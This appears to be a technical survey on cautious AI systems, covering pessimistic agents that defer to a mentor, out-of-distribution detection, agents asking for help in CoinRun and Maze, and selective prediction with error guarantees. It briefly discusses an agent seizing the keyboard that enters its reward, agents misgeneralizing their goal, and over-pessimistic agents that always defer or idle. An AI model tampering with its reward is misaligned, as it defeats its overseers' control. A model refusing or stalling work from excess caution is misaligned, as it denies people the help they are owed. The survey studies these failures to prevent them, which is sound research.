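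In another experiment, there was no help action and the stakes rose with the digit. Naming 0 gave a reward of 1 if correct and a penalty of 2/9 if wrong, while naming 9 gave a reward of 10 or a penalty of 11/9. More cautious policies chose lower digits on unfamiliar images. In another version, help was available only some of the time, and asking for it at other times was penalised. The cautious policies asked often when help was available and never when it was not. A system that detects unfamiliar inputs and then takes a preset safe action could not do this without being told which action was safe in each case.

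The last task was a driving game with several steps. Obstacles appeared only beside the road in training, then on the road in the test. Ordinary policies almost always drove at full speed, while cautious ones slowed down and hit fewer obstacles. Some of the networks had generalised the penalty for hitting obstacles beside the road to obstacles on the road, which was enough to affect the worst case.

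These results show that caution can emerge without a hand-written rule, but only in small tasks. The algorithm stores a separate policy entry for each state and must compute each policy's value exactly. It also treats the transition probabilities as known, so it hedges against mistakes about what is good but not about what an action will do.

### Too many models or too few

Widening the set does not always make an agent more careful. If the chance of breaking the machine could be anything from 0 to 100% at either speed, the worst case is that it breaks immediately at both. Running fast is then worth 2 and running slowly 1, so the robust policy runs fast. If the operator can also leave the machine idle, which earns a reward of 0.3 per step and never breaks it, idling forever is worth 3, so the robust policy never runs the machine again. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in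 which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

With a mentor, the equivalent failure is constant deferral. In a forum post about the paper, Michael Cohen (2020) concedes that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it began to act, and that it may not be useful at a level of pessimism people could trust. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, adds that such an agent may always defer. This is consistent with the theorem that deferral fades, because the theorem gives no limit on how long this takes. Until then the mentor does the work, and where no mentor is available, waiting for one can do harm.

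A set that is too narrow gives false confidence. If running slowly breaks the machine half the time, running slowly earns 1.8, not the 6.9 from the robust calculation. The neural networks in *Learning to Be Cautious* are a narrow set because they share a design and training data, so they can all make the same mistake. When the cautious policy did not ask for help with a letter, the letter usually looked like a digit, such as "o" or "s". With only 1% of the training images and some noise in the rewards, optimising for the worst case produced no extra caution, because the networks had not learned that asking for help gave a reliable reward.

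An agent may not need extreme pessimism to avoid some of the worst outcomes. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent whose operators enter its reward at a keyboard. Its experience fits equally well with a model in which reward depends on the operators' satisfaction and one in which it depends on which keys are pressed. Seizing the keyboard is the best plan under the second model but earns little under the first, so an agent that considers both will avoid it. The satisfaction model should be fairly probable, so a moderate β might be enough. The argument is informal, and it works only for failures that some probable model counts as bad. Avoiding an unknown hazard that only improbable models predict still requires a β close to 1.

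Another option is to search for damaging models. Cohen suggests an adversary that looks for a simple world model that fits past observations but in which the agent's plan turns out badly. This would take far less computation than considering every model, and it could find dangers that a fixed group of similar networks would miss. But a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the plan is safe, because the adversary may have missed the model that matters. Cohen accepts that practical approximations may lose the safety guarantee.

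## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

The agents in the previous section were cautious because they compared the predictions of many models, so they did not need to decide whether an input was unfamiliar. Most systems that abstain use a detector to decide this. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a distribution other than the training distribution, and a detector should flag such inputs before the system acts on its prediction.

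### From a score to an alarm

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design of a detector. A scoring function S gives each input x a number, which should be higher for less familiar inputs. The detector flags x if S(x) reaches a threshold λ, and otherwise the system uses its prediction. A developer with no out-of-distribution examples can still set λ so that 95% of held-out familiar inputs score below it, or so that it limits the error rate on the inputs the system accepts.

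Most scores come from a classifier that already exists. Its last layer gives each class k a number fₖ, known as a logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities, pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σ exp(fⱼ). The layer before that produces a list of numbers z, the features, which summarise the input. The main scores are:

- **Maximum softmax probability:** the largest pₖ. A low value is suspicious.
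- **Energy:** −log Σ exp(fₖ). A high value is suspicious.
- **Mahalanobis distance:** min over classes c: (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c), where μ_c is the average of the features in class c, and the covariance matrix Σ records how features vary within classes.
- **Nearest neighbours:** the distance from z to the features of the k-th closest training example.
- **Likelihood:** −log p(x), where p is the probability density from a generative model of the familiar inputs.

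Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a maximum probability of 0.94 and an energy of −4.07. Adding 10 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy to −14.07, so an input with the larger logits would count as much more familiar under the energy score. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from a class mean, relative to the normal variation within that class. If two features are uncorrelated and have within-class standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a departure of 2 from the mean adds 1 to the squared distance in the first feature and 16 in the second.

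Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, note that the Mahalanobis score works best when each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of features with a similar spread. Nearest neighbours doesn't need this assumption, but the system must store the features of many training examples and search them for every new input. Their method is a compromise between these approaches. It divides each class into clusters and records the lowest and highest values of many internal quantities in each cluster. A new input's score is the number of its values that fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster in its predicted class.

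Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the chance that a detector scores a random OOD input as less familiar than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, but a system in use has only one. The false-positive rate at 95% acceptance is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Some papers, including *OpenOOD v1.5*, use the same name for the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD ones.

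Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of OOD inputs and flags 5% of familiar ones. These are the results for 10,000 inputs:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | OOD inputs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

If 1% of inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), about one alarm in seven is real. To make half of the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.8% without catching fewer OOD inputs.

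This detector is good by the standards of the field. Its AUROC is 0.96 if the scores of familiar and OOD inputs follow bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.78 that flags 5% of familiar inputs detects only 29% of OOD inputs. If 1% of all inputs are OOD, about one in 18 of the inputs it flags is OOD.

### Forty methods and no overall winner

*OpenOOD v1.5* compared about 40 methods under common rules, which earlier work had lacked. Some researchers had tuned their detectors on the test images. In the previous version of OpenOOD, the outliers available for training overlapped with the test categories, so a method could be trained on categories that were meant to be unseen until the test.

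The benchmark separates near OOD inputs, which resemble the training data, from far ones. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as birds and trucks, the near inputs are photographs of other objects, and the far inputs include handwritten digits, textures and scenery. ImageNet contains over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives the AUROC of four of the scores above and of ASH, a method that simplifies the network's internal activations before computing a score.

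| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

ASH was the worst of the five detectors on CIFAR-10 but the best on ImageNet. Nearest neighbours did best on CIFAR-10 but had a lower AUROC than the simple maximum probability on out-of-distribution inputs close to ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues found no method that was consistently best across the full set, so developers cannot safely choose a detector by its score on data other than their own.

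The gap between near and far inputs on ImageNet comes partly from the benchmark's design. ImageNet's 1,000 varied categories make it hard to define nearness by meaning, so the researchers sorted the OOD datasets by how well detectors did on them. On CIFAR-10, where they sorted by content, the gap is smaller for every method in the table.

Data augmentation also helped detection. One version, AugMix, raised the AUROC of ASH on near ImageNet inputs from 0.78 to 0.82. In 2026 Yahiaoui and colleagues reported that their bounding boxes separated familiar from OOD images well on the OpenOOD benchmarks.

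All the methods performed worse when the researchers added blurred, restyled and resampled photographs of familiar categories to the test. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the detector should accept it and the classifier should label it correctly. A detector that reacts to any change in appearance will flag the photograph, but one that ignores appearance may accept a kind of animal that was not in the training data.

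### When detection can be learned

Unlike in most learning problems, the training data for OOD detection contains examples of only one of the two classes, the familiar inputs. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) worked out when these examples are enough. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given only familiar examples, approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of familiar and OOD distributions in a given collection, and the number of examples it needs must not depend on the pair.

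If the collection contains every possible pair, no non-trivial class of detectors can learn detection, because familiar and OOD inputs can overlap. Suppose blurred images make up 10% of familiar inputs and 50% of OOD ones, and that accepting an OOD input is as bad as rejecting a familiar one. Accepting blurred images is then better if fewer than one input in six is OOD, and rejecting them is better if more are. The training data contain no OOD inputs, so a detector cannot learn from them which policy is better.

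Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when the two distributions do not overlap, and even for classes of detectors simple enough to be learnable in ordinary classification. For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that is little practical help because a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different values.

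Fang and colleagues' more useful positive result applies when the familiar data come from one of a finite list of distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each distribution on the list, a single detector is almost as good as possible on the familiar inputs and on every kind of OOD input that might accompany them. The designer must therefore be able to restrict in advance what OOD inputs will look like. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

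*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches more favourable results by relaxing Fang and colleagues' requirement that a number of examples fixed in advance suffice for every distribution in the collection. It uses non-uniform learning, in which the algorithm can collect as many examples as the particular distribution requires, provided that it eventually stops.

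Their simplest algorithm assumes that every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, and that the designer knows τ. The detector accepts everything within τ of a training example and rejects the rest, so it never accepts an OOD input. At first it also rejects many familiar inputs, but the accepted region grows with each training example until it covers nearly all familiar inputs.

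| Assumption | Examples needed may depend on the distribution | Number of examples fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| A gap of known size | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and a known limit on how sharply one of the two densities can change | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
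| No overlap, and familiar inputs spread over a convex region without concentrating on its edge | Learnable | Not learnable |

(A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.)

The first row is still negative because familiar and OOD inputs could be finely interspersed without ever coinciding. A new input that lies between two training examples might then belong to either group. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a share α of inputs is OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) under this assumption alone. For α = 10%, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting every input. Limiting how sharply a density can change rules out such fine mixing and makes some near-OOD detection possible.

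These results help explain how detectors can work in practice despite the impossibility theorems, since real data may well have gaps or smooth densities, but a designer cannot use them to determine whether the data in a particular application do. Like the radius in DRO, the gap τ cannot be determined from familiar examples alone, because the nearest OOD input could be closer than those examples suggest. The number of examples needed can also be enormous. Covering a region ten times as wide as the gap takes on the order of 100 examples in two dimensions and 10¹⁰⁰ in a hundred, unless the data occupy only a small part of the space.

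### Why a dog can look like a cat

Distances are informative only if the features distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that classifiers are not trained to learn such features. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost completely overlapped the cats', and Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Fur and four legs are enough to distinguish a cat from a truck, so training did not reward the network for learning how cats differ from dogs.

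Scores based on logits have the same problem, because the network computes the logits from the features. They also don't separate uncertainty about which label is right from uncertainty about whether the input resembles the training data. The maximum probability can be low for a familiar input when several labels fit it. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and could reasonably have more than one label. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with OOD images, the AUROC of logit-based scores was around 0.6. Conversely, a network they trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks.

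The same failures appeared in larger networks. Across three OOD datasets and 14 models trained or tested on ImageNet, a threshold on the maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images. If 1% of inputs were OOD, only about one in 16 of the images rejected at that threshold would be OOD. Every logit-based score was close to chance at detecting OOD images of striped textures.

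To test whether a better score could solve the problem, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled features from both familiar and OOD images. Real detectors don't have these OOD labels, but even the oracle could not fully separate new examples on difficult OOD datasets. The researchers treat its remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses the same features. This claim is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. The experiment also used features from near the end of the network, and earlier layers may retain details that later ones discard. The bounding-box method monitors several layers partly for this kind of reason.

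In a further experiment, Li and colleagues used OOD examples to select the combinations of features that best distinguished the OOD images, and computed Mahalanobis distance on those alone. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best combinations differed between OOD datasets, and those chosen to detect new kinds of object made the detector worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs. A designer would therefore need to know which OOD inputs to expect to choose the right combinations.

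### Bigger models, ensembles and practice outliers

Larger models trained on more varied data learn more features, so they are more likely to learn the ones that matter. Li and colleagues found that detection generally improved with accuracy across 54 models. It improved sharply when the pretraining data included images similar to the OOD ones, although that arguably makes those images more familiar to the model. Otherwise it improved slowly. The oracle still had an error of over 5% with the features of a very large model trained on images from across the internet, and the best practical detector did much worse than the oracle.

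Another way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to train several networks separately, as an ensemble, and compare their predictions. If they disagree, the training data may not determine the answer. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement reflects a shortage of data like the training set, and should disappear as such data accumulate, even though OOD inputs still exist. They illustrated this by estimating the uncertainty in a classifier's last layer. With more training images, the estimated uncertainty shrank and detection worsened until it was close to a single model's.

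The objection is less convincing for whole networks than for a last layer, because two flexible networks can disagree outside the support of the training distribution however much familiar data they are trained on. But they may still agree on the inputs that matter, such as the letters that looked like digits to the cautious agent.

Outlier exposure trains the network to be uncertain by giving it practice. The developer adds a collection of outlier images to the training data, along with an extra loss that is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability on them:

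total loss = loss on familiar data + α · (loss against equal probabilities on outliers),

where α controls the strength of the lesson. This method had the highest AUROC in *OpenOOD v1.5* on near inputs for CIFAR-10, at 0.95, compared with 0.88 for the maximum probability without outliers. Li and colleagues also found that it improved detection on most of their datasets, though not on handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the practice outliers. Its cost was accuracy on shifted images of familiar objects, which fell by over 10% across the datasets they tested. The network had learned to be uncertain about a wide range of unusual images, including some that it would otherwise have classified correctly.

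A developer can also add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. This approach suits applications where the designer can collect representative examples of what to reject, and is much less suitable for driving, where each unexpected input may be different.

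### When a better model is a worse detector

A generative model appears to avoid the whole difficulty. It estimates p(x), how densely the familiar inputs are packed around x, so it has no need to borrow features from a classifier. However, a low density is not the same as a high probability of being OOD. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x),

and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator.

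Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags inputs far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A very inaccurate model, centred far below 0, flags high inputs and scores 0.92 because the OOD inputs happen to be centred above 0. If they had been centred below 0 instead, this model would have done much worse than guessing.

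The density a model assigns to an input also depends on how finely the model distinguishes between inputs. Suppose half the training images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, with all breeds of each animal equally common. A model that captures the frequency of each breed will typically rate a dog as 100 times less likely than a cat, even though both animals are familiar and breed is irrelevant to detecting other animals.

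Some researchers propose using typicality instead of density. In a bell-shaped distribution with 10,000 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, the densest point is the centre, but almost every sample lies about 100 units away from it, so an input at the centre would be highly atypical. Li and colleagues reply that this conclusion depends on measuring the distance from the centre. If the test used the average of the coordinates instead, the centre would look normal, so someone still has to decide which property matters.

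These difficulties also appear with real images. A model trained on photographs of celebrities did not consistently get better at detecting images from CIFAR-10 as its density estimate improved. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting wildlife photographs but failed badly on textures, because it could accurately restore a texture image after the researchers had added noise to it. The model had learned enough about images in general to reconstruct kinds of images it was not trained on.

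### Catching errors instead

A natural reply to Li and colleagues is that a detector only needs to catch the inputs the model would get wrong, wherever they came from. Suppose a classifier meets 1,000 blurred photographs and labels 900 correctly. A perfect OOD detector would flag them all, losing 900 correct labels to prevent 100 errors, whereas a perfect error detector would flag only the 100 mislabelled photographs.

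The reply is a good one for familiar categories. A model is more likely to mislabel an ImageNet photograph that has several plausible labels, so a low maximum probability may be a sensible reason to abstain even though the photograph is familiar. Li and colleagues tested a language model that classifies pairs of sentences, and found that logit-based scores accepted about 95% of pairs taken from image captions, a source absent from its training data. Those pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so accepting them is harmful only where the model gets them wrong. Li and colleagues say that many applications would benefit more from handling such shifts gracefully than from detecting them.

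The reply does not help with new categories. A classifier whose only labels are aeroplane, cat and truck mislabels every dog, so an error detector would have to catch all the dogs, and their logits can resemble those of easy cases. Zhang and colleagues favour a definition of OOD close to this one, quoting an earlier description of OOD inputs as "test samples to which the model cannot generalize". Under that definition, the failures with unfamiliar animals and striped textures still count in full.

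### Agents that ask too late

An agent that asks for help has to recognise trouble during a task. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could do this in CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run to the right-hand wall because the coin was always there during training. They trained a second agent on levels with the coin in random places to serve as an expert. At each step, the first agent either acted alone or asked the expert to choose the action. The researchers used 1,000 levels to compare ways of deciding when to ask, judging each by how often the agent got the coin at a given rate of asking.

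They first tried five measures of how uncertain the agent was about its next action, such as the probability of its preferred action. Asking for help based on any of these measures was better than never asking. But the agent made most of its requests after it had reached the wall and found no coin. It rarely asked when it came to the coin, the only thing that had changed.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, which learns to map training observations close to a single point and scores new ones by their distance from it. It did slightly better than the uncertainty measures when applied to the game image, and clearly better when applied to the agent's internal features. But asking the expert at random times worked about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the uncertainty measures. They suspect that random requests succeed because they occur throughout the level, so the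 expert often has some influence before the agent misses the coin.

To find out how much better an agent could do, they trained two policies for requesting help on the test levels themselves, which a developer could not normally do. Both did far better than the detectors, and better than the expert playing alone. The policy that received the game image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the first agent's features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

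The agent's features apparently contained no information about the coin. Running right had always been rewarded, so the agent did not need to represent the coin, just as the animal classifier did not need to represent the difference between cats and dogs. A detector using such features cannot flag a misplaced coin, whatever its formula. This also explains why Deep SVDD could help on those features even though its requests were unrelated to the coin's appearance.

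*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. In this version, the agent can take back control after asking the expert for help, and it is penalised for each step the expert controls. No method was consistently best, and all of them performed much worse than a policy trained on the test conditions.

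Choosing a threshold for asking for help is hard when the developer can't test it with the expert or in the new environment. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the situation using the training tasks. They deliberately train a weak agent on only a few tasks and have the fully trained agent stand in for the expert. A policy for asking that works well for this pair is a reasonable candidate for the real agent and expert. The simulation still requires some knowledge of the shift, because the developer needs a rough idea of how badly the agent will perform in the new environment. They found that this way of choosing policies worked well, and that the simplicity of the available policies limited performance.

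Plaut, who supervised the CoinRun study, has since summarised it together with a then-unpublished follow-up led by Pavel Czempin. The work also covers Maze, another game with a misleading goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how an agent trained to find cheese that is always in the upper right corner of a maze will go to that corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. Plaut reports that sophisticated OOD detectors did worse in these games than the simple rule of asking for help after spending a while on a level without solving it.

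The rule works because a mistaken goal in these games usually causes delay. The agent stands in the wrong corner, and nothing terrible happens before it asks. The agent does not need to notice the cheese or the coin, which helps when its features leave them out. But the rule would not protect the vase in front of the coffee robot, since a robot that knocks the vase over on the way to the mug may finish early.

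## Declining to predict, with a bound on the error rate

The threshold on a confidence score determines how often a system abstains and how often it is wrong when it answers. Selective prediction is the study of this trade-off. Like the error detectors in the previous section, it deals with wrong answers rather than unusual inputs.

### What an abstention costs

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a system that knows the probability of each class. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs a fixed amount c. If the most probable class has probability p, naming it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − p is greater than c, so the system should abstain when

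p < 1 − c.

If one error is as bad as ten abstentions, c is 0.1 and the system should answer only when the top class has a probability of at least 90%. With two classes, the top class always has a probability of at least 50%, so the system should never abstain if an abstention is more than half as bad as an error.

When some errors are worse than others, the system should compare c with the lowest expected loss among the possible answers. Suppose the loss is 20 for missing a tumour, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for abstaining. If the chance of a tumour is 4%, answering "no tumour" has an expected loss of 0.8 and answering "tumour" has an expected loss of 0.96. Both exceed 0.5, so the system should abstain, even though the chance that there is no tumour is 96%.

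Penalties for errors and abstentions can be hard to set, especially if the two have no common unit. A designer can instead fix an acceptable error rate and answer as many inputs as possible, or fix the share of inputs to answer and make the error rate as low as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which is to answer when the expected loss is below a threshold.

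Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities. If a network assigns 95% confidence to predictions that are right 70% of the time, the rule will accept them when c is 0.1, and the average loss will be three times the loss from abstaining. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and reports better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class.

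### Reading a risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs:

selective risk = (share of all inputs answered wrongly) / coverage.

Each threshold gives one pair of risk and coverage values, and these pairs form the risk-coverage curve. The table shows six points on a curve from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017). The network classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and its maximum softmax probability was the confidence score. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

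| Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate on the images added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 78.6% | 0.9% | |
| 84.7% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 89.7% | 2.6% | 22% |
| 93.2% | 3.8% | 34% |
| 96.0% | 4.9% | 40% |
| 97.8% | 5.7% | 50% |

Selective risk rises slowly because it averages the new answers with thousands of easier ones. The last column shows the effect of extra coverage more clearly. Raising coverage from 96.0% to 97.8% increases the overall error rate by less than a percentage point, but half of the additional answers are wrong. Under Chow's rule, a developer should extend coverage until the error rate on the next few answers reaches c. If c is 0.3, that happens at roughly 90% coverage.

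The curve depends heavily on the confidence score. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared scores for a model that screens retinal images for glaucoma. At an error rate of 5%, the model could answer 60.8% of cases when the score came from combining its predictions on altered copies of each image, 43.7% when the score was the maximum softmax probability, and 17.5% when it was the spread of predictions across several networks.

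### Answering only where every hypothesis agrees

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, ask whether a system can label some inputs without error. They assume that the training labels are noise-free and that the true labelling rule belongs to a known class of hypotheses. Their strategy keeps every hypothesis that fits the training data and answers only where all of them agree. Because the true rule is among these hypotheses, any answer they all share must be right.

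Suppose patients are ill if a blood marker exceeds an unknown threshold. If the highest healthy reading in the data is 3.0 and the lowest ill reading is 3.4, any threshold between them fits the data. The system answers below 3.0 and above 3.4, and abstains in between. No strategy that guarantees zero error can answer more inputs, because where two thresholds that fit the data disagree, either answer could be wrong.

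For classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line, the system can decide whether to abstain without listing the hypotheses. It adds the new input to the training data with each label in turn. If a line can still separate the classes both times, the system abstains because the data are consistent with either label.

For a finite class of |F| hypotheses and m training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, coverage is at least

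1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 100 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ at 5%, the formula guarantees coverage of at least 99.3%. With a million hypotheses, it guarantees no coverage until there are about 693,000 examples. Problems have been constructed in which coverage is almost as low as the formula allows.

With infinitely many hypotheses, coverage can fall to zero. In one example, the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and a straight line between the arcs separates the classes. The hypotheses agree only inside the polygons formed by the training points on each arc. Because the arcs are curved, every new point falls just outside its polygon, and some line that fits all the training data puts it in the wrong class, so adding training data does not help. With a more favourable distribution, such as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, coverage approaches 100% as training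 data are added.

Large neural networks pose a similar difficulty, since a network can usually fit the training data whatever label it gives a new input. Noisy labels are another obstacle, because even the true rule may not fit the data. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, give a version for noisy data that matches the best hypothesis in the class while abstaining on a shrinking share of inputs. This version requires finding the hypothesis with the fewest training errors, which is computationally hard, so they use an approximation in practice.

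### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure allows some errors and works with any trained classifier. It takes a confidence score, a target error rate and labelled calibration examples that the classifier did not train on. It sorts the examples by confidence, tries a threshold in the middle, and uses the accepted examples to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is below the target, the procedure lowers the threshold to accept more inputs. Otherwise, it raises the threshold. Each trial halves the range of candidate thresholds, so m examples need about log₂ m trials.

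The bound is easiest to see when the system makes no errors. If the true error rate is b, the chance that n independent answers are all correct is (1 − b)ⁿ. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the b that makes this chance 5%. For 300 accepted examples,

(1 − b)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so b = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

Three hundred correct answers in a row show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most about 1%. With three errors among 300 answers, the observed error rate is 1%, but the 95% upper bound is about 2.6%.

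These figures apply to a single threshold fixed in advance. Trying several raises the chance that one will look good by luck, so the procedure divides the permitted 5% chance of failure among them. With 500 calibration examples, it tries nine thresholds, and the bound on the error rate for 300 correct answers rises from 1% to 1.7%.

On CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 calibration images and required the error bound to hold with 99.9% confidence. For a target error rate of 2%, the system answered 84.7% of new images, and 1.5% of those answers were wrong. The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but the system answers fewer images if the scoring method is poor. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the same procedure to identifying molecules from mass spectra. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) uses the stability of the chosen threshold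 to derive a different bound.

A small calibration set can force a system to decline more inputs than necessary, or prevent it from certifying an error rate at all. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared five scores on CIFAR-10 and divided the 5% allowed chance of a false guarantee among 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. Under that rule, certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes at least 171 accepted images without a single mistake. With 250 calibration images, a score based on distance in feature space could not certify the target at any threshold. With 1,000 images, the entropy of the predicted probabilities could certify it, and the system answered 84.8% of the test images with an observed error rate of 2.1%. The system could have answered more images and stayed below 5%, but 1,000 examples were too few to prove it. These results come from one training run.

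### When the inputs change

The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the inputs met in use are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose a system answers 90% of familiar inputs and gets 1% of those answers wrong. After release, one input in ten is of a new kind, and the system answers half of these, always wrongly. Out of 1,000 inputs:

| | Inputs | Answered | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
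| Familiar | 900 | 810 | 8.1 |
| Novel | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 860 | 58.1 |

Selective risk rises from 1% to 6.8%. The abstention rate rises only from 10% to 14%, so a developer who monitors abstentions but lacks correct labels might not notice the higher risk. More calibration data from the old distribution would not help. To keep selective risk below 2%, the system would have to reject about 92% of the novel inputs. The softmax thresholds that Li and colleagues tested on ImageNet rejected only about a third of unfamiliar images on average.

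*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) describes a failure of this kind in a language model trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Half of the test questions came from the same source and half from one of five others, such as news articles or trivia. At 60% confidence, the model was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% on the others. With any single confidence threshold, the model therefore answered too many unfamiliar questions or too few familiar ones.

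The model could answer only 48.2% of the questions in the mixture at 80% accuracy, although a perfect ranking of its answers by correctness would have allowed 74.9%. Kamath and colleagues then trained a second, simpler model to predict the first model's errors from that model's top five probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer.

| Confidence score | Questions answered at 80% accuracy |
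|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% |
| Error predictor trained on familiar questions | 53.7% |
| Error predictor also trained on another unfamiliar source | 56.1% |
| Perfect ordering | 74.9% |

The unfamiliar training examples came from a different source than the test questions, so the improvement did not depend on knowing the exact shift. But over two thirds of the gain came without any unfamiliar examples. The researchers also used the test labels to find the 80% point, so the comparison measures only how well each score orders the answers. A developer would have to choose the threshold without those labels.

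Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, tested what happens when the thresholds stay fixed. Their system recommended for or against a biopsy, or referred the image to a radiologist. On the dataset used for development, it referred 31% of images. On a second dataset, with a different share of cancers and a different way of cropping the images, it referred 84%. The chance that it ranked a random malignant nodule above a random benign one fell from 0.94 to 0.79. In this case the rise in referrals was an obvious warning, but radiologists still had to assess most of the images.

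### The distance from an ideal ordering

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, studied why real systems fall so far short of a perfect ordering. If a classifier is right on 90% of inputs, a perfect ordering accepts all the correct answers first. It makes no errors up to 90% coverage, and at 95% coverage its accuracy is 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. They show that the gap between this ideal and a real system is at most the sum of five terms:

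- **Noise:** some inputs do not determine the label. The gap was larger on photographs whose labels people disagreed about.
- **Approximation:** the model is too simple to represent the best classifier.
- **Ranking:** the system gives some wrong answers more confidence than right ones.
- **Sampling:** a finite dataset gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy. This term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
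- **Optimisation and shift:** training stops short of the best model, or the inputs change.

The sum is only an upper bound, and Rabanser and Papernot concede that the terms interact. For example, a larger model often improves both approximation and ranking.

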